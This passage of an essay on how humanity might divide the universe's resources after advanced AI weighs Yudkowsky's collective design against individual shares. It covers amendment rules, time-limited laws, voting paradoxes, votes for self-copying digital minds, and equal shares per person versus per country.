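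Yudkowsky had once agreed with Rovner, and called his old view "protected memory" libertarianism, after the computer feature that stops one program from interfering with another's memory. He had since learned more and was no longer sure. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design is wrong even with the hatch. He chose the design because he was uncertain, and said that if individuals could merge but a group couldn't separate, he would have started with individuals.

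Yudkowsky's last answer to Rovner is too quick. A rule that protects 20% of people from the other 80% still leaves the 80% free to run their own shares as they like, while a vote to shut out the 20% leaves those people with nothing. Both are impositions, but the second is much worse for the people who lose. Yudkowsky is still right that Rovner's rule isn't neutral, because it also protects a parent who does something dreadful to a baby.

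### Whether holders could reopen a division

Whether division is one-way depends on the other rules. A division could include a clause that lets, say, 95% of holders change the rules. Holders would then keep their own shares but also have a collective process with authority over them. Yudkowsky's argument applies to a division without such a process, and few supporters of division need to insist on leaving it out.

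Holders can also do a lot without changing the rules. If 95% of them want a common plan, they can pool their shares and run 95% of the universe together. But they can't take the remaining 5%, redefine who counts as a holder, or protect a child in a share that hasn't joined. Pooling fails only for decisions that have to bind people who refuse, though these include some of the most important ones.

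If changes required unanimous consent, people could in theory change even those rules. But if just one person in a billion refused to sign anything, we should expect eight refusals among eight billion holders, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 3,000. The existing rules would almost certainly stay in place, which favors anyone who likes them.

A 95% rule is easier to meet but hard to remove, because replacing it takes 95% of holders. Yudkowsky had the same worry about building compromise into his own design, and wanted a sufficiently strong win to be able to rewrite the starting rules entirely. That would make both good and bad rules easier to replace.

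Distance eventually prevents people from amending a division together, even if the rules allow it. A request for holders in Andromeda to vote would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and their answer would take as long to come back. Holders in galaxies that have drifted out of reach can't vote at all. If every spacecraft carries a guard, as Forethought proposes, the guard must either accept new rules by message, which an impostor might forge, or keep the rules it left with forever. People who want to amend a division therefore have to do so before the holders scatter, even if a collective process chose it.

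Yudkowsky's own starting point can also make a bad result permanent. If 80% of people rewrite the process to include only themselves, the other 20% no longer have a vote to undo it. The bill of rights he expected the AI's successor to include might also bind every later system, even if people changed their minds. That might be a very good decision, but it would be as permanent as a programmer's mistake.

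Choosing between the two starting points means comparing these risks. Suppose that among 100 people, a collective start carries a 10% chance that 20 of them lose 100 points each, an expected loss of 200. Starting with shares carries a 10% chance that bad rules make all 100 people lose 30 points each, an expected loss of 300, so the collective start looks better. If bad rules would make each person lose only 10 points, the expected loss falls to 100 and shares look better. Both comparisons require adding up different people's losses, which division was supposed to make unnecessary. The sum also ignores that under the collective start, the same 20 people bear all the losses.

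Another option is to make the first rules temporary. Forethought recommends that major new laws lapse unless people renew them, and thinks this suits decisions we aren't yet wise enough to make, such as how to use space. It cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living. More recently, Intelsat's members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later and brought those into force four years after that. Countries other than the United States found it easier to join because the first terms weren't final.

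Jefferson's reason would be much weaker among people who live for millions of years, since the same generation would remain alive. It is also hard to choose how long a law should last when some minds run much faster than others. A mind that runs a million times faster than ours would experience a 20-year law as lasting 20 million years. Forethought suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

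If shares or rules expire, people also need to agree on what happens next. If all shares lapse when holders fail to renew them, a powerful holder might block renewal to take what everyone else had. Ada wouldn't plant a forest that takes 300 years to mature if she might lose the land in 19. It would be safer to make holdings permanent and let only the common rules expire. The old rules could stay in force until people agree on new ones, but then anyone who prefers the old rules could keep them by refusing to agree.

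People still need some way to change the rules, because new technology can give a rule effects that nobody considered when writing it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a life sentence may be fair when people live for a few more decades and unfair when medicine keeps them alive far longer. Freedom of thought might also need limits if an AI's thoughts can contain beings who are harmed.

### Whether division only moves the disagreement

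Choosing the rules can go wrong in the same way as choosing a use for the valley. Suppose Ada wants to reserve half of space for people not yet born, Ben wants to divide it all among individuals alive now, and Carla wants to give it to communities.

| | Ada | Ben | Carla |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best | Reserve half | Individuals | Communities |
| Second | Individuals | Communities | Reserve half |
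| Worst | Communities | Reserve half | Individuals |

Every option loses to another by two votes to one, as forest, farm and town did. The three voters can't each follow their own rule, because the same star can't belong to both Ben and a fund for the unborn. Arrow's theorem applies here as it did to the valley.

Somebody also has to decide who can vote, and the electorate can grow. Bostrom and colleagues describe three options if digital minds can copy themselves and their copies vote as they do. Society can deny the vote to minds that are the equals of humans, restrict the creation of such minds, or let political power go to whoever pays for the most copies.

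One version of the first option resembles Yudkowsky's rule for matter. Existing voters would split their votes with anyone they create, so a family's total would never change. A voter who made six billion copies of themselves would gain no influence, but each copy would have almost no say in the laws it lived under. Bostrom and colleagues also mention Robin Hanson's suggestion to give more votes to minds that run faster. This would stop people from creating many slow, cheap voters, but it would favour anyone who could afford a fast computer.

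Critics can therefore object that division solves nothing. People who can't agree on a goal must still agree on rules for dividing resources. If they can't, they need rules for choosing those rules, and so on without end.

People still have to make some choices together, as the objection says, but these are easier than agreeing on a single goal for the universe. There are far fewer of them, since nobody has to agree on what to do with each star, and much less depends on some of them. If Ada wins and half of space goes to future people, Ben's share falls from about 10^48 lives to half of that, by Bostrom's estimate. He would hardly notice unless he wants as much as possible. If he had lost an argument about a single goal, he might have ended up with nothing he valued.

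Splitting the difference works for questions of amount, but not for questions such as whether Dan's servants are slaves or whether an AI system can suffer. Someone who thinks the other side is permitting torture would still object to a compromise that permits some of it. People would have to settle these questions together under any arrangement, and dividing resources doesn't make them easier.

Equal shares have the advantage of being an obvious place to stop arguing. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people to try to divide $100 into two piles in a way that would match a stranger's split, and most divided it evenly. They only had to guess what somebody else would think of first, without needing a theory of fairness.

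A test in Yudkowsky's essay rules out many of the alternatives. His imaginary objector, Dennis, says it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he will delete the adviser's own name from any advice before he reads it, so Dennis has to propose a general rule. "Give everything to Dennis" would then no longer name a recipient. But "divide by present wealth" and "give each country the same" both pass the test because they contain no names.

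Which of these rules seems obvious depends on who is negotiating. Eight billion individuals would probably find equal shares per person obvious. Governments are much more likely to do the negotiating, though, and they are used to one vote per country in the United Nations General Assembly. If resources were also divided equally among countries, each of Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people would get about 140,000 times as much as each of India's 1.4 billion. India would insist on equal shares per person, Tuvalu would prefer equal shares per country, and the richest governments might argue for more because they own the rockets.
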